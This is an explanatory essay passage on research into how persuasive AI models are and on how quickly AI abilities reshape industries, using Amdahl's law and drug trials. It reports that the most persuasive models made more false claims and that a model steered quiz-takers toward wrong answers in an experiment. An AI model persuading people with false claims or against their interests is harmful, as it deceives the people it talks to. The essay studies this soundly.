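Researchers disagree about how far machines could surpass people at persuasion. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Sceptics add that famous politicians often owed their success to lucky circumstances, and that salespeople succeed largely by finding willing buyers. Others expect a machine to do much better than people by studying each person's history and tailoring its arguments to them.

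In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in Britain. Participants rated how far they agreed with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. A conversation with GPT-4o moved their ratings by about 9 points on average compared with a control group, while a short written message moved them by about 6. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved ratings by about 16 points, and by 26 among people who had disagreed at first. About 40% of the conversations' effect remained a month later.

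Larger models were more persuasive, but with diminishing returns: each tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.6 points. At that rate, going from 10 points to 16 through scale alone would take about 6,000 times as much computation. Training a model specifically to persuade and telling it to use plenty of facts were more effective than scale. Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than one point. The most persuasive models made more factual claims, and a larger share of them were false. Their advantage therefore seems to come mainly from producing a lot of relevant information quickly, and very little from understanding the individual.

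In another 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared political messages by 24 models in an experiment with 25,982 people. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than much smaller ones. Most of their advantage came from writing coherently and staying on topic, and the best models already did both almost perfectly.

AI can already beat people who are trying hard to persuade. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) offered people bonuses for persuading quiz-takers to choose particular answers, some of them wrong. Quiz-takers chose the suggested answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% when it was a person. The human persuaders weren't professionals, so the result doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

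Real voters seem harder to persuade on some questions than on others. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris before the 2024 US election moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

Nobody can calculate what an ideal persuader would achieve, so these experiments can't show how close people or machines are to the best possible. They are evidence against the idea that larger models alone will soon be able to persuade anyone of anything. They may exaggerate the effects of AI outside the laboratory, because participants had agreed to take part and most voters would probably ignore a political chatbot. If a campaign persuaded one voter in ten to talk to its chatbot and 3% of them switched to its side, it would gain 0.3% of all votes.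 That could decide a close election, but a rival campaign with the same technology could cancel out the gain.

### How quickly abilities change the world

AI can surpass people at a task long before it changes how an industry works. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

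Machines' largest leads fit this pattern, since chess results and formal proofs are easy to check. But researchers can measure a lead only where they can check the answers, so a similar pattern could appear even if machines were just as far ahead in open-ended work.

A rule from computing called Amdahl's law shows how slow steps limit the benefit of fast ones. If a share *f* of a process becomes *s* times as fast, then

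overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*]

Suppose that developing a drug takes ten years, three for research and seven for trials and approval. If AI made the research ten times as fast, the whole process would still take 7.3 years, and even instant research would only reduce it to seven. Smith's observation that US productivity growth has been solid but not exceptional is consistent with this kind of limit, but also with a large effect that has only just begun.

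Better judgement can help even when the work can't be done faster. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail. If AI could choose candidates that were twice as likely to succeed, the same number of trials would produce twice as many new drugs, even if each trial took as long as before.
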